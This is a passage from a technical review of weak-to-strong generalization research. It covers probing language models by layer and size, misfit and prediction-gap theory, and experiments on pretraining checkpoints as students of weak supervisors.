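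The increase is hard to interpret because only the last layer was probed. A base model uses that layer to predict the next word, so a probe on an earlier layer might have scored higher than 72%. In that case, fine-tuning could have just carried an existing concept forward to the last layer. It might also have adapted the model to the format of the task, as training on unlabelled text can do. Experiments in 2026 began to separate explanations like these.

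### Replications and related methods up to late 2026

No published work appears to have repeated generative fine-tuning in a weak-to-strong experiment on reward models. Outsiders cannot replicate the original experiment exactly because the comparison data and models belong to OpenAI. But open models and preference datasets are widely available, and researchers have used them to study other parts of the original work.

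EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. The group also used the weak labels to fit probes to the pretrained student's activations. It tried the probes' predictions as final answers, as replacement labels for the student, and as a way to remove suspicious labels from the training data. All three generally did worse than ordinary training on weak labels, although they occasionally helped. Because the probes were fitted before any fine-tuning, these experiments do not test the two-stage method that Burns and colleagues had suggested. Activations from the middle layers worked slightly better than those from early or late layers, which adds to the doubt about probing only the last layer. The group did not study reward models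 or generative fine-tuning.

Wen and colleagues used chat preferences and a base model as the student, so generative fine-tuning would have been a natural method to include. It was not among the four earlier methods they tuned by hand, nor among the agents' methods they describe in detail. Several of those methods used the student's answers to prompts or its frozen representations to select or correct weak labels. They relied on salience that was already present and did not try to raise it with more text.

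*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) includes a step that resembles generative fine-tuning but uses the weak labels. Some of its students first train on the text of the responses that the weak supervisor chose, then learn from weak preferences. The first step teaches them to write the kinds of responses that the supervisor chooses, including those it chooses by mistake. Burns and colleagues avoided that problem by training on all the responses.

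Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) came closest to extending the idea, in *GRAM*. Like Burns and colleagues, they argued that ordinary pretraining does not prepare a model well enough for comparing responses. In their first stage, a model learns to write two different responses to the same prompt, one after the other, without any information about which is better. Because both responses are in the same text, the model can learn how responses to one prompt tend to differ, whereas the method of Burns and colleagues presented each response separately. In the second stage, the model learns from preference labels to answer "A" or "B".

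With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 400,000 pairs of responses, this method beat a standard reward model by 11.0 points on RewardBench, a test of reward models. It scored 5.1 points higher than a model that also answered "A" or "B" but skipped the first stage. Some of that 5.1-point gain may come from the method's label smoothing rather than the unlabelled text. Label smoothing trains the model towards 90% confidence in each label instead of 100%, and Wang and colleagues found it critical. The experiment used ordinary preference labels, so it did not test whether the first stage helps a student resist a weak supervisor's errors.

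Later work also raises the question of whether gains from a dataset's own text would carry over to other data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, such as two datasets about helpfulness. Students that did well on the original dataset often lost much of their advantage on the others. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on but by only 0.52 on another.

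Le and colleagues suspected that training had shifted the students' representations towards features of a single dataset. They added a penalty on the squared distance between the student's activations and those of a frozen copy of the original model. The method with this penalty was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of accuracy gains on the original and new datasets. It still failed in some cases, including one where the student scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on a new dataset.

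Generative fine-tuning moves the representation towards the text of one dataset, which is the opposite of what this penalty encourages. It could therefore make preferences easier to learn on that dataset but harder to transfer to others. Burns and colleagues tested their reward models only on the kind of data that had supplied the text. Le and colleagues used students that had already been trained as chat assistants, whereas a base model has not. These students had already seen many conversations, so they may already have gained whatever a base model gains from reading such text.

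## How linear readability varies with layer and model size, 2019 to 2026

Burns and colleagues probed only the last layer of their students, but since 2019 other researchers have probed language models at every layer, and more recently at several sizes within one family. In models that predict the next word, they usually find that concepts are easiest to read from layers well before the last. Probes generally do better on larger models, but a probe can reach a higher final accuracy on a larger model without needing fewer labels or transferring better to new data.

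### Probing every layer

To measure how readability varies with depth, researchers fit a separate linear probe to each layer of a frozen model and plot the probes' scores on new inputs against depth. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names of places, people and works through Llama-2 models and fitted probes to predict locations and dates. Readability rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

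The best layer's test score overstates how readable the concept is, because chance errors help determine which layer scores highest. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and a probe on any of them would score 70% on unlimited data. With 200 test examples, each measured score has a standard deviation of about three points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 80 scores would average about 78%. The best score for a model with 24 layers would average about 76%, so the larger model would wrongly seem better. The real inflation is smaller because the errors of neighbouring layers are correlated. With 36,000 test examples, the inflation would be at most about half a point.

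The usual remedy is to choose the layer on separate validation data or fix it in advance, as Gurnee and Tegmark did when they compared models at 60% of their depth. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) instead chose the intermediate layer with the best benchmark score and reported a gain of at least 2% over the last layer. Some of that gain could come from this selection, although averaging over many tasks limits the problem.

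### Different depths for different properties

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) measured how deep in BERT eight linguistic tasks are handled. BERT's large version has 24 layers. They gave a probe a weighted mix of all the layers and recorded which ones received the most weight. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score.

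On both measures, the tasks followed roughly the order used in a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing). The 12-layer version of BERT had the same general order, with each task at a similar relative depth.

The evidence that BERT works through these steps one after another is weak. One measure, the improvement in scores from each added layer, was largest in layers 1 to 7, while the other, the mixing weights, was concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow clues, so a task's apparent depth depends partly on how many of its examples are easy. Some semantic information was spread over nearly the whole network. The order also did not hold in every sentence. In "he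 smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city, and changed this to an organization only after they had identified it as the thing being "smoked". A successful probe also does not show that BERT uses the information it detects.

### The last layer is rarely the best

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the layers of several kinds of language model on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gains were 2% to 16%, and the best layers were often near the middle. These two findings are better evidence for intermediate layers than the number of tasks they won, which means little by itself. If 24 layers were equally good and differed only by noise, some other layer would still beat the last one on about 23 tasks in 24.

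The reason may be that the last layers specialize in predicting the next word. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of an image model that predicted parts of an image in sequence, but rose through to the last layer in four image models that did not. One of those four was DINOv2, a successor to the DINO students in OpenAI's image experiment, so last-layer probes were probably a better choice in that experiment than on the language benchmarks.

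The choice of layer can affect which concept a probe finds, as well as its accuracy. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it mentioned "Bob". On one task, Bob's answer depended only on whether a sentence contained a negation word. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Probes on middle layers usually still identified the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the wrong answer the model was about to give.

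The truth was still linearly readable in the late layers. When Mallen and colleagues trained last-layer probes on Bob's prompts with correct labels, they reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. But on Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained there could learn either.

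In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's most difficult ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79 at a layer chosen on validation data. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53 and one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87, so the method recovered about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores. The share recovered was generally larger for more capable base models.

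### Higher accuracy and fewer labels

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) is the most detailed study of model size. Wu and Wei probed 20 base models from five families, using 32 to one million labels. One task was to tell true statements from false ones, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so chance performance gives an error of 0.5.

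The main probe reads every layer and every token. With a million labels, its error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 on the largest (72 billion). Each doubling of size cut the error by about 14%. In the other families, the reduction per doubling ranged from 7% for Ministral-3 to 24% for Qwen3.5, so a model's size predicts its readability much better within a family than across families.

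To separate final accuracy from the number of labels needed, Wu and Wei fitted this curve:

E(D) = F + (0.5 − F) · D₀ / (D₀ + D)

D is the number of labels, F is the error the probe approaches with unlimited labels, and D₀ is the number of labels at which its error is halfway from chance to F. D₀ was about 8,200 for the smallest model and about 240 for the largest. With 1,000 labels, the fitted curves give errors of roughly 0.46 for the smallest model and 0.14 for the largest. The smallest model therefore looks almost unreadable with 1,000 labels, although a million would bring its error down to 0.18.

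Wu and Wei also tested an ordinary linear probe on the last token at a single layer, which is closer to the probes in weak-to-strong experiments. It got halfway with fewer labels:

| Qwen2.5 size | Vector width | Best layer | Extra error at last layer | Labels to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 16 of 24 | 0.084 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 18 of 28 | 0.085 | 395 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 27 of 36 | 0.056 | 127 |
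| 7B | 3,584 | 19 of 28 | 0.049 | 99 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 31 of 48 | 0.022 | 65 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 45 of 64 | 0.025 | 63 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 64 of 80 | 0.018 | 15 |

The layer comparison used 100,000 labels. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model.

As models grow, the number of labels a probe needs falls less regularly than its final error does. In Wu and Wei's general law, D₀ is inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so each doubling reduces the labels needed by about 30%. When they let the exponent vary, the all-layer probe needed 36% fewer labels per doubling in Qwen3.5 but only 7% fewer in Ministral-3. For someone with a few hundred trusted labels, how much a larger model helps could therefore depend heavily on the model family.

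Grammaticality is also generally easier to read linearly in larger models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fitted probes to 25 models on 67 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for Pythia-14m (14 million parameters) and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B (14 billion). Size was the best predictor of success, although these two models also come from different families.

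### Transfer to new data

A probe can score well on statements like those it trained on by using a feature that merely correlates with truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested for this by training probes on one set of simple statements and testing them on others. The probes generally transferred better on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models than on the 7-billion-parameter one. On the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

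The two directions along which the models' vectors varied most suggest why. Along these directions, the smallest model's vectors for statements such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark call a feature salient if the vectors vary a lot along its direction, which is close to prominence as defined here. By that measure, a general concept of truth became more prominent with size, at least in one model family and on simple statements. Readability and prominence need not increase together, however. In the DINOv3 image models that Kutluozen and colleagues tested, position became easier to read with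 size while its share of the variance fell.

To check whether the probes merely detected likely text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely words. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be improbable. But the experiment could not distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, accuracy improves more clearly than transfer. To measure transfer, they retrained their probes with one country, state, borough or period left out, then tested them on the part left out. The error below is the share of other items whose predictions were closer to an item's correct location or date than its own prediction was, so 0.5 is random. R² is the share of variation the probe explained in the ordinary test.

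| Probe's target | R², 7B | R², 70B | Left-out error, 7B | Left-out error, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.473 | 0.433 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.133 | 0.119 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.158 | 0.122 |
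| Dates of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.264 | 0.200 |

Probes on a model ten times larger were hardly better at placing towns in a country left out of their training data. One possible reason is that the model represents which country a place is in, and the probe learns from its labels where each country lies. Such a probe would have no information about where a missing country lies. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes did much better than random and usually got the direction of the missing country right. For dates, especially those of works and headlines, transfer did improve with model size.

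### When readability stops improving

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example of a concept whose readability levels off as models grow. It probed for pairings that the prompt sets up and the model has to track as it reads. In the Pythia family, probe accuracy was near chance for models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 for all the models with at least one billion. The Pythia probes always read the middle layer, which avoids selecting a lucky layer but could miss an improvement elsewhere. A second family showed a similar pattern, but it is harder to assess because the published code does not include the step that chose the layers.

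### Wider vectors and more knowledge

Larger models have wider vectors, which give a linear probe more weights. A probe on d-dimensional vectors can memorize about d random labels, or roughly 8,000 on the largest Qwen2.5 model. The extra weights do not explain why probes on larger models need fewer labels, because extra weights alone would normally make a probe overfit more when labels are scarce.

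Width could still help in another way, by giving the probe more features to combine, as in the random networks that Kutluozen and colleagues studied. Wu and Wei's data cannot rule this out. Width predicted the number of labels needed almost as well as parameter count did, and it was slightly better at predicting the final error on true and false statements for models left out of the fit. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models in the table have the same width and needed almost the same number of labels to get halfway (65 and 63). This is consistent with width mattering more than total size, though it is only one pair.

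The number of layers is a less likely explanation. Wu and Wei compared three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes. On all six tasks, the larger model's error was lower on average by about as much as the size law predicted.

Researchers can control for width by giving every probe the same number of inputs. Gurnee and Tegmark did this by keeping only the directions along which a model's vectors varied most. The probes could order places and dates fairly well from relatively few of these directions, but needed more to predict exact values. Untrained models and random labels would also be useful controls, but Wu and Wei did not test random labels.

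Probe error may be lower in a larger model because the model has stored more facts, because it represents them more readably, or both. A small model may not have learned where Bruce Darnell served, in which case no probe can read that fact from it. Larger models have probably retained more facts from their training text, and may also have memorized more benchmark answers.

One of Wu and Wei's other tasks partly separates these. They built conversations in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim, using only facts that a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model had judged correctly. The probe had to detect agreement with false claims. Its lowest error was between 0.10 and 0.15 on the smallest base model and below 0.10 on every larger Qwen2.5 model. Readability apparently improved with model size even for facts that a small model mostly knew, although some of the small model's correct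 judgements may have been guesses.

### What a last-layer score misses

A last-layer score can understate what a fully fine-tuned student could learn, because fine-tuning can carry a concept forward from a middle layer. This may help explain why Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole student worked better than training a linear probe on fixed representations, a result that *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* takes as its starting point. Even the best layer's score is not an upper limit, because fine-tuning can also build features that no layer had.

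Probing only the last layer also distorts comparisons between students. In the table above, using the last layer added 0.084 to the smallest model's error and 0.018 to the largest's, which would overstate the gap in readability between them by 0.066. A researcher might then attribute to size an improvement that the smaller model would have partly gained from fine-tuning.

Choosing a better layer is harder with only weak labels. If the supervisor relies on word overlap, the layer whose probe best matches its labels may be the one where overlap is easiest to read. Mallen and colleagues propose taking the earliest layer whose validation AUROC is at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first to reach 0.88. This favours middle layers over later ones that may follow the model's output, but it requires correct validation labels, which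 could come from easy questions that people can check.

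## Predicting gains from both models' representations, 2024 and 2025

A student's gain depends on its supervisor's mistakes as well as on the target, so predicting the gain requires information about both models. Starting in 2024, researchers derived formulas for the gain that involve both models, and in 2025 they tested a measure that needs no correct labels, unlike probes and transferability scores.

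### The gain is at least the disagreement

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) related the gain to how far the trained student disagrees with its supervisor. They call this disagreement misfit and measure it as the average squared difference between the two models' outputs over all possible inputs. Their main theorem is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

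where both errors are average squared differences from the correct values. In other words, the student gains at least as much as it disagrees.

The theorem assumes that the models predict numbers and minimize squared error. The student must keep its representation fixed and learn only a function on top of it. It chooses this function from a convex set, such as the set of linear readouts, in which any weighted average of two functions is also in the set. One function in the set must give the correct value for every input. The student must also find the function in the set closest to the supervisor's over the whole population of inputs, as if it had unlimited weak labels. The theorem holds regardless of how the supervisor learned or what kind of mistakes it makes.

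In the proof, each function is a point and squared error is squared distance. Training picks the point in the student's set nearest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex and contains the target, the lines from the trained student to the supervisor and to the target meet at an angle of at least 90°. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the target is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. For linear readouts with no penalty on large weights, the angle is exactly 90° and the gain equals the misfit.

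Charikar and colleagues also proved a version of the bound for students that can only approximate the target and that see a limited number of weak labels. This version adds error terms, including one proportional to the square root of the student's lowest achievable error. Another shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

In the synthetic experiments, the gain and the misfit were almost equal, even with a nonlinear function after the readout, which makes the set non-convex. The gain also tracked the misfit when the models predicted molecular properties, essay scores and ratings in French reviews.

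For molecules, the gain matched the misfit less closely than the theorem might suggest, so the extra error terms matter on real data. Charikar and colleagues used a pretrained network called MolBERT as the student and report averages for eight supervisors on each of three datasets. In all 24 cases, the gain was smaller than the misfit, so the student's error was higher than the simple bound, the supervisor's error minus the misfit. For four of the eight supervisors on ESOL, a solubility dataset, that bound was negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

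Ranking the eight students by this bound still identified the best one on two of the three datasets. But the ranking requires the supervisor's true error, which can be measured only with correct labels, and the misfit, which can be measured only after training the student.

### What misfit leaves out

The theorem assumes that the target is accessible, in that the student can express it. If the student can't, disagreeing with its supervisor may lead to a loss instead of a gain. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the roles, so that the model with the better representation supervised the other. The student then did worse than its supervisor by about as much as the two disagreed.

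The theorem also concerns squared error, which can improve while accuracy falls. Take the earlier supervisor whose labels match the truth in 60% of cases and a rival concept, word repetition, in 90%. If all labels and features are coded as +1 or −1, and each student fits a linear readout to the weak labels by least squares, the results are:

| Student represents | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain | Misfit | Student's accuracy |
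|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Repetition only | 1.60 | 1.64 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 50% |
| Both | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 50% |

The student that represents only repetition can't express the target, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it disagrees with its supervisor without gaining anything. The theorem does apply to the student that represents both features. Its squared error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit, but its accuracy is 50%, against the supervisor's 60%. It gives the wrong answer whenever the two features conflict, but its output is then 0.6 instead of 1, and this lower confidence reduces its squared error.

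Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover classification. They note that in their regression setting, a student's disagreement with its supervisor always moves it towards the truth, whereas in classification the kind of disagreement might matter. Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, and the table suggests that the difference is serious when the student represents what misled its supervisor.

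### Which errors the student copies

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) derives the effect of weak labels from the two models' representations, so its approach doesn't require training the student first. The paper treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to a fixed representation, with squared error and a penalty on large weights.

They first split each representation into two parts. The principal part consists of directions in which the training sample closely reflects the whole population, so what a model learns from them carries over to new inputs. The representation tends to vary most in these directions. In the simplest case where there is a second part, it consists of a great many directions that each vary very little, and in which any two inputs have almost nothing in common. A model can use these directions to memorize a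 training example's label, but this hardly changes its output for any other input.

The next step is to describe what each model can express. For the student's n training inputs, let K be the n × n table of inner products between their principal representations. (An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) Then define

P = (K/n) (K/n + cI)⁻¹

Here, I is the identity matrix, and c combines the penalty on large weights with a contribution from the non-principal part. Multiplying a list of labels by P keeps the part that the model can express through its principal representation. Along a direction of strength λ, P keeps a fraction λ/(λ + c) of the labels' component. If c is 0.1, for example, P keeps 91% along a direction of strength 1 and 9% along one of strength 0.01. P is a softer version of the projection onto ten strong directions used earlier in the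 derivation for random label noise.

Xue and colleagues compute one such matrix for the supervisor, P_w, and one for the student, P_s, on the same inputs. Let y be the list of correct labels. As far as the principal parts are concerned, the supervisor's outputs are about P_w y. The student trains on those outputs and ends up predicting about P_s P_w y, while the ceiling model trains on the correct labels and predicts about P_s y. The difference between the ceiling and the student is therefore P_s(I − P_w)y, and its average square is what they call the prediction gap:

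prediction gap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

In the formula, (I − P_w)y is the part of the correct labels that the supervisor misses, and P_s keeps the portion of it that the student can express. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the prediction gap nearly equals the student's error. More generally, when the weight penalties are small and the representations are well behaved, the student's error is about the prediction gap plus the ceiling's error.

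The formula excludes supervisor errors that can't be represented in the student's principal directions, even if the student memorizes all of them during training. Such harmless memorization is known as benign overfitting. Early stopping, by contrast, helps only by keeping the student from fitting the wrong labels.

Benign overfitting requires a lot of capacity to memorize. In Xue and colleagues' example, the number of dimensions grows faster than the square of the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that square is a million, far more than the few thousand entries in a language model's vector at one layer. This growth rate doesn't give an exact threshold, and full fine-tuning gives a model many more degrees of freedom than a linear probe has. Still, overfitting often harmed the students in OpenAI's reward-model experiments.

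### An example with η = 0.6

In the same example, the correct answer y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's one principal feature is y itself. The supervisor's is

q = √η · y + √(1 − η) · ζ

where ζ is noise that is independent of y and also has variance 1, and η is the share of q's variance that comes from y.

With η = 0.6, the supervisor's best prediction of the correct answer y is 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is 0.4y − 0.49ζ, so its mean squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student can express multiples of y but not ζ, so it learns to predict 0.6y. Its error is 0.4y, which gives a mean squared error of 0.16. The student has copied the supervisor's tendency to predict values too close to zero, but not the noise. If only the sign of the answer mattered, the supervisor would be right about 78% of the time and the student would always be right.

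On the training examples, the student reproduces the supervisor's outputs almost perfectly because it memorizes the noise in its many weak directions, so its misfit there is close to zero. On new inputs the misfit is 0.24, which equals the gain, as the theorem of Charikar and colleagues implies. Estimating a gain from disagreement therefore requires measuring the disagreement on inputs the student did not train on.

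The gain can disappear even when the target remains accessible. Suppose that the student in the example has ζ as a second principal feature. A linear probe trained on correct labels can still recover y perfectly, and the ceiling is still perfect. But the student can now represent all of the supervisor's errors, so it copies the supervisor's prediction in full. Its error rises from 0.16 to 0.40, and its gain falls to zero.

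### A measure without labels

The formula for the prediction gap contains the correct labels. To remove them, Xue and colleagues considered the worst case over all possible labels. The prediction gap can be no larger than the average squared label times the square of

‖P_s(I − P_w)‖

which is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch any list of numbers. It lies between 0 and 1. A low value means that the supervisor can express nearly everything the student can, so the student should end up close to its ceiling whatever the task is.

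They tested the measure in three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors:

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What the student trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three properties of molecules | Linear readout |
| NV-Embed-v2, a model that turns text into vectors | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Linear readout |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | All weights |

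Xue and colleagues produced the 150 transformers by pretraining models of three widths and saving each one after every pass, from 1 to 50. The Qwen experiment followed the procedure of Burns and colleagues. In all three experiments, students made fewer errors when the measure was lower, and the rank correlations were strong.

For Qwen-7B, the measure follows the theory even less closely, because full fine-tuning changes the representation. Xue and colleagues instead used the pretrained models' activations from across the layers. Activations from the last layer alone worked less well, as they often do for probes on language models.

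The measure also depends on four settings, which control how many directions count as principal and how strongly P shrinks the weaker ones. In the Qwen experiment, Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations for each dataset and reported the best result. Someone without correct labels could not choose the settings this way, so the best correlations overstate how well the measure would do for them. Even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on all three datasets, which is probably a better guide to its performance in practice. With the embedding models, some settings gave weaker correlations.

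Size doesn't explain these results. Among the language models with at most 8,000 activation dimensions, the measure still predicted the student's error well, but the number of dimensions and the number of principal dimensions did not. In the molecular experiment, a supervisor of width 64 produced a better student than one of width 128, probably because the narrower supervisor had pretrained for longer.

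A harder test would compare the measure with the supervisor's accuracy. Better supervisors usually produce better students, and the measure falls as a supervisor's representation covers more of the student's, so it may mainly reflect which supervisors are good. That would be useful when no labels are available, but it would be weaker evidence that the measure captures which mistakes a student copies.

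### Fixed students and unspecified concepts

Each experiment kept the student fixed, so none shows that the measure can be used to choose among students. That use is doubtful because a useless student that represents nothing can't copy any errors, so P_s is zero and the measure takes its best possible value. Giving a student more principal directions generally raises the measure, even when one of the new directions is the target. Comparing students therefore also requires the ceiling's error, which takes correct labels to measure. Researchers who later varied the student used its probe accuracy as the predictor instead.

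The measure also can't rank concepts, because it depends only on the two models and the inputs. Suppose that both models in the example with η = 0.6 also represent a second number, u, without any noise. The student matches its ceiling when the task is to predict u and has an error of 0.16 when the task is to predict y, but the measure is 0.63 for both tasks. OpenAI could not have used it to determine whether human preferences would be harder for its students to learn than some other property of the same responses. The full formula for the prediction gap distinguishes the two tasks only because it includes their correct labels.

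What the measure predicts is also the student's error, and this can move in the opposite direction from the gain. In the original example, with only y as the student's principal feature, a better supervisor has these effects:

| η | Measure | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
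| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

As the measure falls, the student becomes more accurate and recovers a larger share of the gap, but it gains less over its supervisor because there is less left to gain.

### Dimension, data and shared mistakes

The student in the example knows the exact value of y, which its supervisor doesn't. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a student whose advantage is instead using its knowledge more efficiently. Lei draws the same distinction in the lecture slides *W2S* and puts the work of Xue and colleagues among the explanations based on new knowledge.

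Dong and colleagues focus on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of parameters a model has to adjust to reach nearly its best performance on a task. A low intrinsic dimension is close to what accessibility means here, because a model that has to adjust few parameters needs few labels.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* uses the example of naming a car's brand from a photograph. A strong student model can look at the logo, which is simple, while a weak model relies on the car's overall design, which takes many more features to describe. Because the weak model learned from a limited number of labels, it makes mistakes that depend on details of the design. Those details have almost nothing to do with the logo, so the mistakes act like random noise for the student. According to the paper, the student's error from this noise shrinks in proportion to d/N, where d is the student's intrinsic dimension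 and N is the number of weak labels.

The student inherits all of the supervisor's error in the features that both models use. Suppose that limited training data gives the supervisor an error of 0.20, half of it in these shared features. With d = 10 and N = 1,000 weak labels, the student inherits the shared 0.10 and only 1% of the other 0.10, for a total of 0.101. Ten times as many weak labels would reduce the total only to 0.1001.

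This theory covers mistakes that come from having too few labels, but not those of a supervisor that would follow word overlap however many labels it had. *Discrepancies are Virtue* usefully supplements PGR by comparing the student with the strong model trained directly on the correct labels that the supervisor learned from. If that model does better than the student, there was no reason to use a weak supervisor.

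Shin and colleagues (2024) looked at the training data instead of the models. Some inputs contain an easy pattern that the supervisor can use, some contain a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some contain both. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label inputs with both correctly, and the student can learn the hard pattern from those labels. The student can then answer inputs that contain only the hard pattern, where the supervisor has to guess. Their key result is that the gain depends on the density of inputs with both patterns. A student that represents the target well could still gain little from a dataset with few such inputs. Xue and colleagues object that this line of theory explains corrected errors only by the student's failure to fit the wrong labels, and so leaves out benign overfitting.

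Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the models' answers. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so the paper's similarity measure corrects for this and reflects how far the models' mistakes coincide. Students gained more from supervisors that were less similar to them.

This is compatible with the results of Xue and colleagues, whose measure favours supervisors that can express most of what the student can. Goel and colleagues predicted the gain, while Xue and colleagues predicted the student's final error. In the last table, the supervisor that most resembles the student leaves it with the lowest error but also the smallest gain.

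## Probe accuracy and weak-to-strong performance across pretraining, 2026

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026), Wei Yao and colleagues used one supervisor with hundreds of students, whereas Xue and colleagues had tested their measure on one student with many supervisors. The students were checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. The study compared how accurately a linear probe could read preferences from each checkpoint with how accurate that checkpoint became after training on weak labels. It appears to be the most direct published test of whether linear readability predicts weak-to-strong performance. Probe accuracy and accuracy after training were clearly correlated, but much of the correlation could arise because most abilities improve early in pretraining.

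### Pretraining as a starting direction

Yao and colleagues began with a theory in which a concept is a single direction. An input x is a list of d random numbers whose variance is the same in every direction except v, where it is larger. The correct answer is f(v*·x), where v* is the target direction and f is a fixed function. The supervisor applies the same function to a somewhat wrong direction. The student is also a direction, w, which training turns step by step to fit the supervisor's answers. All directions have length 1, so the dot product of two of them is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

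A student that starts in a random direction is almost unaligned with the target. With d = 4,096, the product w·v* is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The theory also assumes a hard concept, for which f has no overall linear or quadratic trend, so the training signal is very weak at that starting point. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to d, the student gets no closer to the target in the limit of large d, even with correct labels.

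Pretraining gives the student a better starting point. In the theory, this is the direction of greatest variance in the unlabelled data. The weak labels determine whether the student uses this direction or its opposite. The quality of the starting point depends mainly on ρ = |v·v*|, the alignment between this direction and the target.

Weak labels can still help a student that starts close enough. Within a region where w·v* is above some threshold τ, their pull towards the target is at least

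μD² − φD

Here D is the student's distance from the target, μ describes how strongly the loss curves, and φ is an upper bound on how far the supervisor's mistakes can distort the gradient. The expression is positive only when D is greater than φ/μ. When the student is closer than that, the supervisor's bias may cancel the pull toward the target. The student's error therefore falls at first, then levels off at a value set by this bias and the training step size.

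The theorem guarantees a gain in fewer cases than this description suggests. Weak labels do not change a student that already agrees with its supervisor everywhere, so if the supervisor's own direction is inside the region, at distance D_w from the target, the inequality implies that φ is at least μD_w. The floor includes the term 2φ²/μ², so it is at least twice the supervisor's squared distance. A gain is therefore guaranteed only if pretraining puts the student inside the region while the supervisor is outside it. The region that Yao and colleagues could derive is also small, reaching between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from the target for three example curves. In their simulations it could extend to about 50 degrees, but that is the angle implied by the alignment of 0.65 they had chosen, so the real edge may be further out.

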